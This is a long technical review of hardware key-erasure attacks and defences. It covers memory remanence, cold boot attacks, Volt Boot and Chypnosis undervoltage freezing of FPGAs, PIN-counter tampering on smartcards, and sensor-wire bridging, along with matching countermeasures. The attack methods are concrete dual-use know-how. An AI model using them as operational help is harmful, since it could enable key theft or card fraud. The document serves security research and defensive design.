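Many devices now keep their secrets in SRAM on the same chip as the processor. In *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory*, Skorobogatov (2018) measured how long this kind of memory kept its data in four microcontrollers from the 1990s and 2000s, with the pins grounded. At room temperature, the data lasted from about 8 milliseconds in one Texas Instruments chip to half a second or more in the Motorola chips. At −30 °C, it lasted from seconds to minutes. Samples of one model from the same batch sometimes differed more than the averages of different models did, so a test on a single chip proves little about the rest.

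Hoque and colleagues tested a later Texas Instruments microcontroller by writing a picture into 2 kilobytes of its SRAM and cutting the power for longer and longer periods. At room temperature the picture began to break up after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C almost all of it survived for 600 milliseconds. That gives an attacker ample time to interrupt the power and restart the chip under their control, but far too little to cut open a package and move a memory chip elsewhere.

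Sources disagree about whether remanence increases or decreases as transistors shrink. *Tamper Resistance* says that it seems to have increased. Hoque and colleagues found the opposite in three separate memory chips from one manufacturer, tested at room temperature. The chip with 250-nanometre features held data longest, and the 90-nanometre chip lost it soonest. Both trends are plausible, because smaller transistors tend to leak more but manufacturers also work to reduce leakage in low-power products. Feature size is therefore a poor guide to how long a given chip will hold a key.

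In his 2018 study, Skorobogatov also found a cheap way to shorten the decay. Normally the supply voltage falls to zero and stays there. He made it dip briefly below zero, which turns on diodes that are an unavoidable by-product of how the transistors are made, and the charge in the cells drains through them. A 5-microsecond dip wiped the SRAM in every microcontroller he tested. It worked just as well in the cold, where the data would otherwise have lasted for minutes.

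Previously, a designer who wanted such a fast wipe had to buy one of the few chips with special erasable cells. The new method needs only a change to the power circuit and would reduce *M* to almost nothing. But Skorobogatov tried it on older designs, with features of 0.35 micrometres or more, and called for tests on denser modern chips.

### Cold boot attacks on ordinary computers

Laptops have no mesh or alarm, so a thief has plenty of time to prepare before cutting the power. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that this weakens disk encryption, because the software has to keep the disk's key in DRAM while the disk is in use, even when the screen is locked.

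They tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures the fastest memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in 35. They then cooled the modules of four machines to about −50 °C with an ordinary can of compressed-air duster before switching off:

| Machine | Time without power | Wrong bits, normal temperature | Wrong bits, about −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
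| Dell, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| Toshiba, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| Dell, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| IBM, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

After an hour in liquid nitrogen, outside the computer, one memory module had 0.17% of its bits wrong. A module that had lost all its data would have about 50% wrong, since half the bits would match by chance. A 1978 experiment had already shown that a DRAM chip could keep its contents for a week at that temperature, but few people who designed security software knew about it.

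In the simplest version of the attack, the thief restarts the computer with a small program that copies the memory before anything overwrites it. Cutting the power first prevents the operating system from clearing the memory. If the computer wipes its memory when it starts, the thief can chill the memory module and move it to another machine. The team recovered keys from five disk encryption systems, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. With BitLocker's default setting, the computer loaded the key into memory before anyone typed a password, so the attack worked even on a laptop that had been off for days.

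The team also developed a way to repair damaged keys. The standard cipher AES expands a 128-bit key into eleven "round keys" of 128 bits each, and encryption software usually keeps this whole key schedule in memory to save time. The round keys depend on one another in a known way, so errors show up as inconsistencies. DRAM cells also nearly always decay in a predictable direction. With 10% of the bits decayed, the team could reconstruct almost any 128-bit AES key within seconds.

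Keys for the older cipher DES are easier still to recover, because each bit of the key appears in about 14 of the 16 subkeys. Even when half of the bits that could decay had done so, leaving about a quarter of all the bits wrong, the method had a better than 98% chance of finding the key. Skorobogatov's 20% rule is therefore unsafe for a device that stores the key schedule as well as the key. *FrozenTRU* (Kaihara, Tibouchi and Abe, 2026) extends these methods to a newer kind of key, used in signatures based on NTRU, a lattice scheme of the type meant to resist quantum computers.

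Halderman and colleagues also suggested a way to make errors in the recovered memory hinder the attacker. The device fills a large block of memory with random data, computes a hash (a short digest that changes completely if any input bit changes) and stores the key combined with that hash. To recover the key, the attacker has to recover the entire block without error. This suits a key that is not in use, but the device has to hold the key in memory in its ordinary form while using it.

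### What later memory changed

Newer DRAM usually loses its data faster. The firmware company 3mdeb tested DDR4 and DDR5 modules, the two most recent generations for ordinary PCs. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that an attacker is unlikely to get useful data from most of them after about ten seconds at room temperature, though some modules last longer. An earlier post, *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), reports that many modules already had close to 50% errors at the first reading, almost immediately after the power was cut. These figures are for uncooled memory, so they are much less reassuring if a thief chills the modules with a cooling spray.

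Computers also began to scramble their memory. The memory controller combines the data with a pseudorandom stream, mainly to prevent electrical interference from long runs of identical bits. This also makes a copy of the memory look like noise, but scrambling is much weaker than encryption. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016), in *Lest We Forget*, reversed DDR3 scrambling using at most 128 bytes of known content, then reduced that to 50 bytes. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, broke the improved scrambler that Intel introduced for DDR4.

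Proper memory encryption works better. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the DRAM under a key that stays on its own chip, so a frozen module holds only ciphertext. The protection depends on that key disappearing at a reset or power loss, so the hardware still has to erase one short secret. *Dataplant* (2019) describes encryption as secure but too complex and power-hungry for many cheap devices.

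Cheap devices remain vulnerable to cold boot attacks. In *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, Won and Bhasin attacked a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer whose memory chip is stacked on the processor, which makes it hard to remove. Using equipment that cost less than $10, they chilled the stack and restarted the computer from their own memory card. At −30 °C they recovered 99.7% of a test image, and they also extracted the key to an encrypted disk. At −10 °C they recovered little more than at normal temperature. The same attack failed on the processor's cache because the startup code clears the cache but not the main memory. *DeepFreeze* (2021) used a cold boot attack on the same type of computer to recover a machine-learning model.

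A memory chip could also erase itself. *CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that destroys its contents row by row whenever it receives power, and accepts no commands until it has finished. An attacker would have to power up the chip to read it, so slow decay of the cells wouldn't help them. Moving the module to another computer wouldn't help either, because the erasing circuit moves with it.

Another common precaution is to keep keys in SRAM inside the processor instead of in DRAM. Hoque and colleagues measured SRAM data retention of 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), an overview of attacks on smart-home devices, is therefore too optimistic as a general rule when it describes retention in the processor's SRAM as minimal after a brief power loss, even at very low temperatures. Short retention also protects only against attacks that need the power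 to go off.

### Keys burned into SRAM

Imprinting happens while the device is working normally, unlike the fading described so far, which starts when the power fails. *Tamper Resistance* reports that one security module had run for some years with the same master keys. When someone switched it on after the keys should have disappeared, about 90% of the relevant memory cells took on the values of the old key bits.

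The keys in such modules were for DES, which uses 56 bits, so recovering 90% of the bits correctly would leave five or six wrong. With six errors, there are about 32 million combinations to try, which is trivial for a computer. Gutmann (2001) notes in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* that DES keys also carry parity bits, which made the attacker's job even easier by helping to locate errors.

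Gutmann explains how a stored value can leave a physical mark. Fast-moving electrons become lodged in a transistor's insulating layer and change the voltage at which it switches. A steady current also gradually moves atoms along the metal wiring, a process called electromigration. A cell that always holds the same bit wears unevenly, which changes the balance between its two halves. That balance determines which value the cell takes at power-up. Cutting the power can't undo this wear, even with a crowbar circuit.

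Gutmann cites tests in which SRAM transistors showed small but measurable changes after 100 to 500 seconds of stress, and therefore advises against leaving a key in one place for more than a few minutes. The changes reverse on their own, faster at higher temperatures. In those tests, the time needed to read a cell returned to normal after about an hour and a half at 75 °C, nearly two months at 20 °C and around three years at 0 °C. An attacker who steals a module can therefore make the changes last longer by refrigerating it.

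A measurable change in a transistor does not by itself make a key readable. Later work shows that chips made after the 1980s can still reveal old data simply by being switched on, although Gutmann thought this was less likely than with older chips. Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, stored a black-and-white image in six commercial SRAM chips and heated them to 85 °C to speed up ageing. After as little as four hours, an imprint of the image was visible in the power-up pattern.

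The method compares the chip's power-up pattern before and after ageing, but a thief will rarely have a record from when the chip was new. One chip also gave only a partial image, though combining several chips that held the same data improved it. Combining chips helps a thief recover a key only if the manufacturer put the same key in more than one device.

The usual defence, which the IBM 4758 uses, is to invert the stored bits at regular intervals, so that every cell spends as much time holding a one as a zero. In Gutmann's example, the device does this once a minute and records whether the key is currently inverted. Inversion works for keys but would be impractical for large amounts of data.

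Inversion can help an attacker if it is done carelessly. Loop-AES, one of the disk encryption programs that Halderman and colleagues broke, kept a normal and an inverted copy of each key schedule in memory and swapped them periodically. Hardly any other software does this, so a matching pair made the keys easy to identify, and an attacker could compare the two copies to find bits that had decayed. Gutmann's version avoids the problem by keeping only one copy.

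Inversion also doesn't protect the circuits that use the key, because the device must restore the true bits before calculating with them. Gutmann describes RSA encryption chips that may send parts of a private key down the same wires about a million times per operation. He suggests feeding these circuits dummy data when they are idle, which uses extra power and shortens the chip's life. He gives no example of anyone recovering a key from this kind of wear, so for now the attack is only a possibility.

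The evidence on radiation is thinner. Weingart's survey and *Tamper Resistance* both say that radiation can burn in the contents of RAM. Gutmann accepts that radiation shifts the voltages at which transistors switch, but thinks this helps little in recovering data in practice. He sees a greater danger in radiation disabling the erasing circuit. None of the three reports an experiment in which someone recovered a key this way.

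### What remains in erased flash

Erasing flash or EEPROM removes most of the stored electrons from each cell's insulated gate, and the chip reads the cell as empty once the charge falls below a threshold. Normal reads don't detect the small charge that remains, but Skorobogatov measured it in *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* (2005) by varying the conditions under which a microcontroller reads its own memory.

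In the PIC16F84A, a common microcontroller, flash cells that had once held charge were still distinguishable after 100 erasures, while the EEPROM on the same chip was almost clean after ten. Cells naturally vary by more than the trace left by old data, so each cell had to be compared with its own earlier reading after one more erasure. Cells that had been programmed shifted again, and the others stayed the same.

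Other chips were harder to read after erasure. On the newer ATmega8, he could recover data only if the erasure stopped within 100 microseconds, whereas a normal erasure takes 10 milliseconds. Texas Instruments' MSP430 family regulates the voltage of its internal memory, which blocks this kind of measurement. The simplest defence was to program every cell to the same value before erasing. After that, he found it practically impossible to tell which cells had held data, but a device under attack may not have time for the extra step.

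An attacker can also make the erase itself fail. In his 2018 study, Skorobogatov disturbed the supply voltage of three types of microcontroller just before a full erase. The main memory then held its charge longer than usual, but the security fuse, a separate setting that stops outsiders from reading the chip, cleared normally. Because the erase circuit runs on a timer, it stopped before the data was gone, and the data could then be read. The brief voltage dip that wipes SRAM effectively can therefore help data survive in flash, so a chip with both kinds of memory needs testing for both.

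Flash cells wear out, so larger flash devices, such as memory cards, spread the wear by writing each new version of a file to fresh cells. This defeats one of Gutmann's precautions. He advises writing random data to unused cells 10 to 100 times before storing anything sensitive there, because cells show the clearest traces of the first data they hold. On these devices, he points out, each of those writes goes to a different place, and the sensitive data then goes to yet another fresh location. Cells that the device has retired as faulty can also hold old data, and ordinary software can't reach them. If the device encrypts data before writing it to flash, any data left there is ciphertext.

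## Can an attacker stop the erasure before it takes effect?

The easiest erasure to stop is one that depends on power the attacker supplies. A smartcard has no battery and draws its power from whatever reader it is put in. It stores its keys and counters in EEPROM, which holds data without power but needs a fairly high voltage to change it. If an attacker withholds that voltage, the card can still read its secrets but can't erase them. The response time *R* is then infinite, so more sensitive sensors don't help.

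### Cards that could read but not write

The pay-TV subscribers who taped over a contact on their cards used this weakness to keep channels they had stopped paying for. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, the trick also stopped the value counter from falling on some payphone cards, which gave the holder unlimited calls. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* mentions public telephones where this happened by accident, because a dirty or bent contact kept the phone from deducting units from anyone's card.

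Card makers then moved the high voltage inside the chip. The pay-TV cards of the mid-1990s used a small circuit of diodes and capacitors to raise the ordinary 5-volt supply to 12 volts, which left no contact to tape over. But the capacitors are large enough to find under a microscope, and an attacker can destroy them with a laser or an ion beam. The chip still works but can't erase anything, so the attacker can experiment on it without risking the data. The attack became more expensive because it now required laboratory equipment instead of a strip of tape.

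The counter that limits PIN guesses depends on the same kind of write. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who gets three guesses before the card locks has a 0.03% chance of finding it. If the counter never changes, the thief can try every value in less than three hours at one guess a second. Destroying the circuit that generates the high voltage also stops the counter from changing.

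An attacker may not need to damage the card if its program checks the PIN before recording a failed attempt. Someone who can tell from the card's power consumption that a guess was wrong can cut the power before the card writes the new count. Kincses's *On Avoidance of Attacks Against the PIN Error Counter of Smart Cards* includes monitoring and manipulating the power among the ways to keep the counter from changing. It also proposes cooling the card until it can still read its memory but can't write to it.

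The remedy is to count each guess as a failure before checking the PIN. Anderson's chapter recommends that the card lower the counter, check that it has changed, ask for the PIN, and raise the counter again only if the PIN is right. An attacker who cuts the power then still loses a guess, and the check detects a failed write. Kincses suggests a second counter as a further check. Java Card, a common operating system for these cards, lets a program group several writes so that the card restores the old values if the power fails partway through. If lowering the counter is part of such a group, an attacker can get the guess back by pulling out the card, so Java Card also provides a way to write outside the group.

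Battery-backed SRAM applies the same principle to keys, because cutting the power destroys the key. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), Kömmerling and Kuhn pointed out that a smartcard had no room for the continuous power supply this requires. An attacker can therefore disable a card's erasing mechanism while the card is off, before switching it on. They still considered zeroization highly effective for larger modules such as the IBM 4758.

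They also found smartcard chips with a sensor mesh that only set a flag when it broke, leaving the erasure to software. Attackers often disabled the part of the processor that interprets instructions, which would prevent that software from running. The designers of the 4758 avoided this problem by keeping the main processor out of the tamper response.

### Short disturbances and radiation

Even with continuous power, a device won't erase its secrets if its sensors miss the attack. Anderson and Kuhn reported that voltage detectors in many devices ignored very short disturbances to avoid false alarms, and that attackers could use fast signals to reset the protection without destroying the data. A brief voltage drop on the DS5000 security processor sometimes released the memory lock without erasing the secrets.

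An attacker can also get past a sensor by disturbing two conditions at once. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe clock sensors that worked perfectly at normal voltage but missed an irregular clock pulse if it coincided with a carefully shaped change in the power supply. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this weakness.

Radiation could disable the response more permanently. Gutmann notes that it shifts the voltages at which transistors switch, which can freeze part of a circuit in its current state and lock out the erasing circuitry, so the alarm has no effect. The mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it works as an attack is weak, because he gives no dose and names no device defeated this way. He adds that high-end cryptographic devices carry sensors for ionising radiation, as the 4758 does.

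### How far a shaped charge travels before the circuit reacts

The shaped charge that Weingart describes would destroy the erasing circuit before it could act. Its jet would travel at nearly 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometres) per second, crossing 3 centimetres in about 4 microseconds and 5 centimetres in about 6.6.

The electronics would have difficulty acting that quickly. In the earlier crowbar example, with a one-ohm path to ground, the supply voltage took 23 microseconds to fall to a tenth of its value, by which time the jet would have travelled about 17 centimetres. IBM's 4770 overwrites its most important keys in less than a millisecond, but a jet at full speed would travel 7.6 metres in a millisecond.

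After destroying the circuit, the attacker still has to open the package and reconnect power to the memory before its contents fade. If the crowbar never grounds the power pin, the pin is left floating. In Skorobogatov's room-temperature tests with a floating pin, three of eight chips kept their data for 4.6 to 13 seconds, and the other five for about a fifth of a second or less. Weingart's estimate of a few seconds to a minute therefore fits low-power or chilled memory, but a leakier chip would give the attacker almost no time to reach inside.

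The jet would also have to hit the erasing circuit without damaging the memory, which may be only centimetres away on the same board. Weingart writes that suppliers offered sample kits to universities to promote precision cutting and welding with such charges, so the technology was obtainable. But the survey names nobody who has used one against a security device, and the attack remains theoretical.

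Defenders' use of explosives is better documented. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* pieces together from open sources how the United States protects its nuclear weapons from thieves, including with shaped charges that destroy essential components. Explosives don't always erase information completely, either. In tests on a control device carried aboard airborne command posts, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the device's protective detonation. Programmers then rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart on the chip, so that no surviving fragment would hold both.

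### Volt Boot: keeping the memory powered while the rest is off

Cutting the power stops a processor from running any program that would erase its memory. It normally also erases the SRAM inside the processor chip, which is why some designers keep keys there instead of in separate DRAM. *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2022) describes an attack called Volt Boot that cuts the processor's power while preserving the SRAM's contents.

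Designers divide modern processor chips into power domains so that parts can run at different voltages or be switched off separately to save energy. Each domain has its own supply pins, which connect to components on the circuit board outside the chip. An attacker can attach a second power supply to the domain that contains the target memory and then disconnect the device's main supply. The processor stops at once, but the memory keeps its contents for as long as the second supply lasts. The attacker then restarts the device with different software and copies the memory.

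The team first tried the traditional method, chilling a Raspberry Pi 4 to as low as −40 °C and interrupting its power for a few milliseconds. About half the bits in the processor's cache (its small, fast working memory) were wrong afterwards, so cooling had preserved nothing. Volt Boot keeps the memory powered throughout, so the decay time doesn't matter.

They tested it on three Arm-based chips: the Broadcom chips in the Raspberry Pi 3 and 4, and NXP's i.MX535, which is used in multimedia devices.

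| Memory | Device | Recovered after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| First-level caches, with a simple test program | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Everything |
| Vector registers, which some encryption software uses to hold keys | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Everything |
| First-level data cache, with Linux running | Raspberry Pi 4 | All of a 4-kilobyte array; 86% to 92% of a 32-kilobyte array |
| Second-level cache | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Nothing |
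| General on-chip memory | i.MX535 | About 97% of bits correct |

The missing data had been moved or overwritten, and none of it had decayed. Linux had moved parts of the larger array out of the cache before the attack, because the array was as big as the cache. The graphics processor on the Raspberry Pi chips uses the second-level cache when the device starts, so it had overwritten the old contents. The i.MX535's startup program likewise overwrites a small part of the on-chip memory, which it uses as scratch space. A key is so small that an attacker would probably recover all of it, unless it was in one of the overwritten areas.

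Wiping the memory during shutdown is no defence, because an abrupt power cut stops the wiping routine too. Merging the power domains would work but would reduce performance and increase energy use too much. Mahmod and Hicks favour dealing with the data at the next start, for example with hardware that resets all on-chip memory before any software can run, though they found such resets uncommon. The device can also refuse to start software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, or use TrustZone, Arm's system for separating secure memory from the rest, to block access to the retained data.

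All these defences assume that the attacker must run the chip again to read its memory, so they don't protect against someone who can read the memory cells directly while the processor is stopped. Volt Boot also provides little evidence about secure coprocessors, because none of the three devices had a mesh or a circuit to ground the memory's supply. An attacker on a 4758 would have to get through the mesh before reaching the memory's power pin.

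### Chypnosis: freezing the chip before it can respond

Volt Boot cuts power to the logic but keeps the memory powered. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) achieved a similar result when the logic and memory share one power supply. The researchers quickly lowered the supply to the hibernation voltage, which is too low for the chip's logic to switch but high enough for its memory to keep its data. The circuits that should have erased the secrets stopped along with the rest of the logic.

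This voltage range exists because a chip needs a higher voltage to switch signals than to hold stored data. To pass on a signal, a transistor has to charge the wires and transistor inputs connected to it. The clock signal, which tells every part of the chip when to take its next step, needs strong drivers to reach the whole chip. A memory cell that is holding its value only has to maintain its own two internal voltages. As the supply voltage falls, the clock therefore stops before the stored data disappears.

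The team worked with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures. They ran a counter on an AMD Artix-7 at different clock speeds and supply voltages. Above 0.85 volts, it worked at every speed up to 150 MHz. As they lowered the voltage, the counter failed first at the fastest clock speeds, and at about 0.63 volts and below the chip lost its configuration. Between those limits, the counter stopped at some settings but the chip kept its data. The range was much wider on Microchip's PolarFire SoC, from about 0.9 volts down to 0.2. When they restored that chip's supply, the counter resumed where it had stopped.

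A frozen chip can't reliably report its own condition, so the researchers also checked from outside. Switching transistors emit a faint infrared glow, and in a test circuit on a third chip, an AMD Kintex-7, the glow disappeared at 0.555 volts. A laser aimed at the clock circuits also showed that they had stopped switching.

Earlier researchers had tried to read a chip's memory at low voltage. An early draft of *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack set off the chip's low-voltage detectors. The chip then wiped its registers, the small memories that hold the values a circuit is working on, and only the SRAM kept its contents. Encrypting the SRAM therefore seemed a sufficient defence. The speed of the voltage drop changed the outcome.

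### The same drop, slow and fast

The Kintex-7 has a built-in voltage monitor that takes up to a million readings a second and raises an alarm if the supply leaves a range the customer sets. The PolarFire chip has an anti-tamper module whose warnings include one for low voltage and one for a slow clock. The team connected both of these warnings to the input that erases the chip immediately. They then lowered each chip's supply voltage at two speeds.

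| Chip | Time to reach hibernation voltage | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Kintex-7 | 400 milliseconds | Yes |
| AMD Kintex-7 | 80 microseconds | No |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC | 61.6 milliseconds | Yes, both warnings |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC | 430 nanoseconds | No, neither warning |

The fast drop was 5,000 times quicker than the slow one on the AMD chip and about 143,000 times quicker on Microchip's PolarFire. The PolarFire did not erase itself after the fast drop.

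The comparison is convincing because each chip's sensor worked when the voltage fell slowly. The attacker also faces a different race here. The device doesn't need to finish before someone reads the memory, which could take days. It needs to detect the drop and complete its response while its own logic still works:

*D* + *R* < time for the supply to fall from the alarm limit to the hibernation voltage

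On the PolarFire, the attack succeeded more often when the team gave the anti-tamper module a slower clock. That supports this explanation, since a slower clock gives the module fewer cycles to act. At 20 MHz, 430 nanoseconds is less than nine clock cycles, and at 2 MHz it is less than one.

The AMD result is harder to explain. If the supply fell steadily from 1 volt to 0.555 volts and the alarm limit was 0.95 volts, the voltage would have spent about 71 microseconds below the limit before the chip froze. A monitor taking a reading every microsecond should have detected the drop. Mitard and colleagues suspect that each reading takes several stages to process and so arrives late, although AMD's documentation doesn't mention this. The monitor also shares its converter with other sensors, which could make its readings of this supply less frequent. The monitor has a separate power supply and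 probably kept running, but its control registers may have stopped.

A faster sensor would help if the reading came too late, but not if the alarm circuitry had already frozen.

### A better alarm system, and sensors that did notice

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that checks a computer's software at startup and protects its keys. Its alert handler collects warnings from sensors and can respond by resetting the chip or erasing keys. By default, it first lets software try to fix the problem, which takes hundreds of microseconds. The team switched on the handler's fastest option, in which hardware responds in as few as four clock cycles.

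They tested the design on the Kintex-7, using that chip's voltage monitor as the sensor. An 80-microsecond voltage drop defeated the design, and the key registers never received the random values that should have overwritten them. The sensor had already failed at this speed, so the result doesn't show that the alert handler was too slow. Four cycles at OpenTitan's 24 MHz take about 167 nanoseconds, so with an instantaneous sensor, an attacker would need a drop faster than that. The team considers this feasible with the same equipment, though the fastest drop they report is 430 nanoseconds. They didn't test a manufactured OpenTitan chip, which would have different sensors and electrical properties.

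The clearest evidence that detection isn't enough comes from two clock sensors published in 2025. Dumitru and Yarom, two of the Chypnosis researchers, had designed them with others to counter attacks that stop a chip's clock to read its registers. When the clock stops, the sensor raises an alarm and connects the sensitive registers to a source of random numbers. The next clock pulse is supposed to overwrite the secret with those numbers.

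One version uses a standard clock-generating circuit that reports when it loses its reference signal. The other sends the clock signal through a chain of delays and compares it at several points. If the clock has stopped, the signal is the same at all of them. This version also uses the alarm as the final clock pulse needed for the overwrite.

Mitard and colleagues added a small circuit to each to record whether the alarm had gone off. In both cases it had, and *D* was short. But the registers could not store a new value at the hibernation voltage, so *R* never ended and the secrets stayed in place.

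### Reading the frozen data

An attacker who stops the erasure still has to read the key from a chip that can't run a program, and reactivating the chip would also reactivate its defences. The team used two methods that read stored values from outside the chip.

The first attack shines an infrared laser through the back of the chip while adding a small ripple to the supply voltage. The ripple changes the light reflected by transistors that are on, but not by those that are off, so the image shows whether a cell holds a one or a zero. The contrast was lower than on a chip at normal voltage, but still enough to distinguish ones from zeros. Attackers can rent the microscope for a few hundred dollars an hour.

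The other method sends high-frequency signals into the chip's supply lines and measures the reflections, which change very slightly with the values in the registers. The team used it on an Artix-7 running the AES circuit from OpenTitan, which splits each byte of the key into three random-looking shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct the byte. Normally the shares change each time the chip uses the key, so averaging many measurements doesn't reveal them. On a frozen chip they stay the same, so the attacker can measure them as often as necessary.

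The team first collected 20,000 measurements with known values to learn what each bit looked like. They then averaged 400 measurements of the target and recovered all 24 bits of the three shares, which gave them the first byte of the key. An AES key has at least 16 bytes. They argue, plausibly, that an attacker could repeat the process for the other bytes because the chip can hibernate indefinitely, but they didn't demonstrate it. The attacker needs a similar chip to practise on and must know the encryption method, how it splits the key and the key's length.

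### How widely the attack applies

All three chips were 28-nanometre FPGAs. FPGAs have more capacitance to charge than chips with fixed circuits, so their logic may fail at a higher voltage, leaving a wider voltage range for hibernation. Mitard and colleagues accept that this may make FPGAs more vulnerable. They also point out that the voltage sensors they defeated were fixed circuits built into the silicon, and that earlier work had found the same low-voltage state in the SRAM of ordinary microcontrollers.

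The attacker must control the chip's core supply, and circuit boards normally have capacitors that keep this supply steady. The two AMD boards were research models with no capacitors on the core supply. On the Microchip board, the team removed 491 microfarads of capacitance and left about half a microfarad. An attacker targeting a finished product would have to make similar changes without triggering a sensor on the case.

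A secure coprocessor with a mesh would make that much harder, because the circuit board is inside the protected package. The 4758 also monitors its supply and runs its tamper circuit from a battery, so losing main power would not disable the response. But its key memory depends on the same battery, and Smith and Weingart's account of botched battery changes shows that people can reach it. The Chypnosis experiments don't show whether a sudden partial drop in battery voltage could freeze such a circuit before it closed the crowbar.

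### An erasure that needs no clock

The idea for the remedy came from the failed clock sensors, which could still raise an alarm at the hibernation voltage. A register consists of flip-flops, cells that each hold one bit and normally take a new value only at a clock pulse. Many flip-flops also have an asynchronous reset, which forces them to a fixed value without waiting for the clock. Chip makers design these reset paths to work slightly beyond the permitted conditions, and the team found that they still worked on a hibernating chip.

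In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn similarly recommended that smartcards have a sensor that reacts if the clock stops for longer than about half a microsecond. They warned that besides resetting the processor, the chip had to ground its registers and internal wires quickly, or an attacker could still read the values on them.

Resetting every bit to 0 creates another leak. Each 1 that changes to 0 draws a little current, while a 0 that stays 0 doesn't, so the chip's power consumption would reveal how many 1s the secret contained. Mitard and colleagues avoid this by storing every secret bit in a pair of flip-flops, once as it is and once inverted. One flip-flop in each pair resets to 0 and the other to 1. A random bit, chosen in advance, decides which of the two holds the true value.

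If the secret bit is 1 and the zero-resetting flip-flop holds the true value, the reset changes it from 1 to 0 and its partner from 0 to 1. If it holds the inverted value, it is already at 0 and its partner at 1, so neither changes. If the secret bit is 0, the same two outcomes occur in the opposite cases. The random bit makes both outcomes equally likely whatever the secret is.

This design resisted the attack on both the AMD and Microchip chips. The team calls its overhead modest, which is fair compared with the earlier clock sensor but less so compared with no protection. On a small AES circuit, power consumption rose from 116 to 143 milliwatts and the maximum clock speed fell from 197 to 151 MHz. The circuit also needed almost three times as many of the FPGA's basic logic blocks. The original sensor had already added all of those extra blocks, and the version with asynchronous resets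 uses slightly fewer in total, 4,075 against 4,079. If a design splits its key into shares, protecting one share is enough, because the others are useless without it.

### What the manufacturers advised

The researchers reported the attack to AMD, Microchip and the OpenTitan project in June 2025 and kept it confidential until September. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* states that the company believes its Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips are affected. It lists twelve other product families as under investigation, and AMD still gave no verdict on any of them when it revised the bulletin on 17 December 2025. AMD says the attack could work on any chip that lacks an effective way to clear its secrets when the voltage drops.

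Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists the PolarFire SoC as affected and reports that research into other product families is under way. Microchip and AMD both advise customers to add a clock monitor and an asynchronous reset to their own designs. AMD believes this can be effective but has not confirmed it, so the evidence that it works comes from the researchers who proposed it.

Customers configure FPGAs themselves, so they can add the protection to chips they already own if their products accept updates. They can't change the fixed circuits that decrypt the configuration as it loads. Microchip was still assessing the risk to those circuits, but considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would extract their keys during programming, because the chip derives the keys in several layers and customers usually program it only occasionally and in a trusted place. That reasoning doesn't cover the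 keys a customer's own design uses every day after the product ships.

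## Can secrets be taken without setting off the erasure, or by undoing it?

The Chypnosis attack works only if the voltage falls faster than a sensor can react. Other attacks can take days, because no sensor registers them or because the attacker can restore whatever the device erases. Faster electronics don't help against these attacks, which succeed because the attacker reaches the secret in a way the designers didn't anticipate.

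### Bridging a sensor wire

An attacker can fit a bypass around part of a sensor wire and then cut that part. The monitoring circuit still measures a complete loop, so the attacker can work through the gap for as long as necessary.

The bypass may change the loop's resistance, but the circuit has to tolerate some variation. Bypassing one turn of Weingart's hundred-turn coil lowers the resistance by 1%. Copper's resistance rises by about 4% when it warms by 10 °C, so a monitor for a copper coil would need alarm limits several times wider than 1% unless it corrected for temperature. Nichrome's resistance varies much less, so the limits can be tighter, but a careful attacker could choose a bypass with the same resistance as the wire it replaces.

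Designers of wire-in-epoxy packages assumed that nobody could reach the electronics without breaking a wire. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* explains why that assumption is unsafe, though it doesn't name a case of someone stealing a key from a commercial security module by bridging its wires. The 4758's plastic lines are also much harder to bridge than wire.

### Exposing a chip while it runs

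Battery-backed SRAM seems to protect its data, because disturbing the chip is likely to interrupt its power and erase the contents. Many engineers believed that nobody could strip the packaging from a running chip. Skorobogatov (2018), in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?*, tested this belief on a Vasco Digipass 270, the login device mentioned earlier, whose microcontroller keeps a signing key in SRAM. Removing the battery for more than a few seconds made the device useless, and so did resetting the chip, which wiped the keys and the user's PIN.

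He masked the rest of the circuit board and dissolved the epoxy above the chip with acid while the battery stayed connected. This took several minutes and exposed the chip's surface and the fine bonding wires that connect it to the board. It caused no short circuits, and the device still worked normally afterwards.

Anderson's chapter cites this as proof that an attacker can reach live circuits protected by wires in epoxy. Skorobogatov's own account supports a narrower conclusion. The only wires he mentions in the epoxy are the bonding wires, so the device apparently had no sensor that could have detected the acid. A mesh like the 4758's would be harder to get through, because a solvent would probably damage it.

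Skorobogatov also didn't read the key. He proposed doing so by touching the chip's data lines with fine needles, a technique he demonstrated in the same paper on a different chip, a smartcard from the early 2000s. Cutting a few of the card's data lines with a laser made its processor step through the whole memory, which he could then record one data line at a time. Encrypted memory would make this harder, and newer chips would require an ion-beam machine, which he says an attacker can rent for less than $100 an hour.

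### Payment terminals whose alarms worked

British shops use terminals that read a customer's bank card and accept the PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each.

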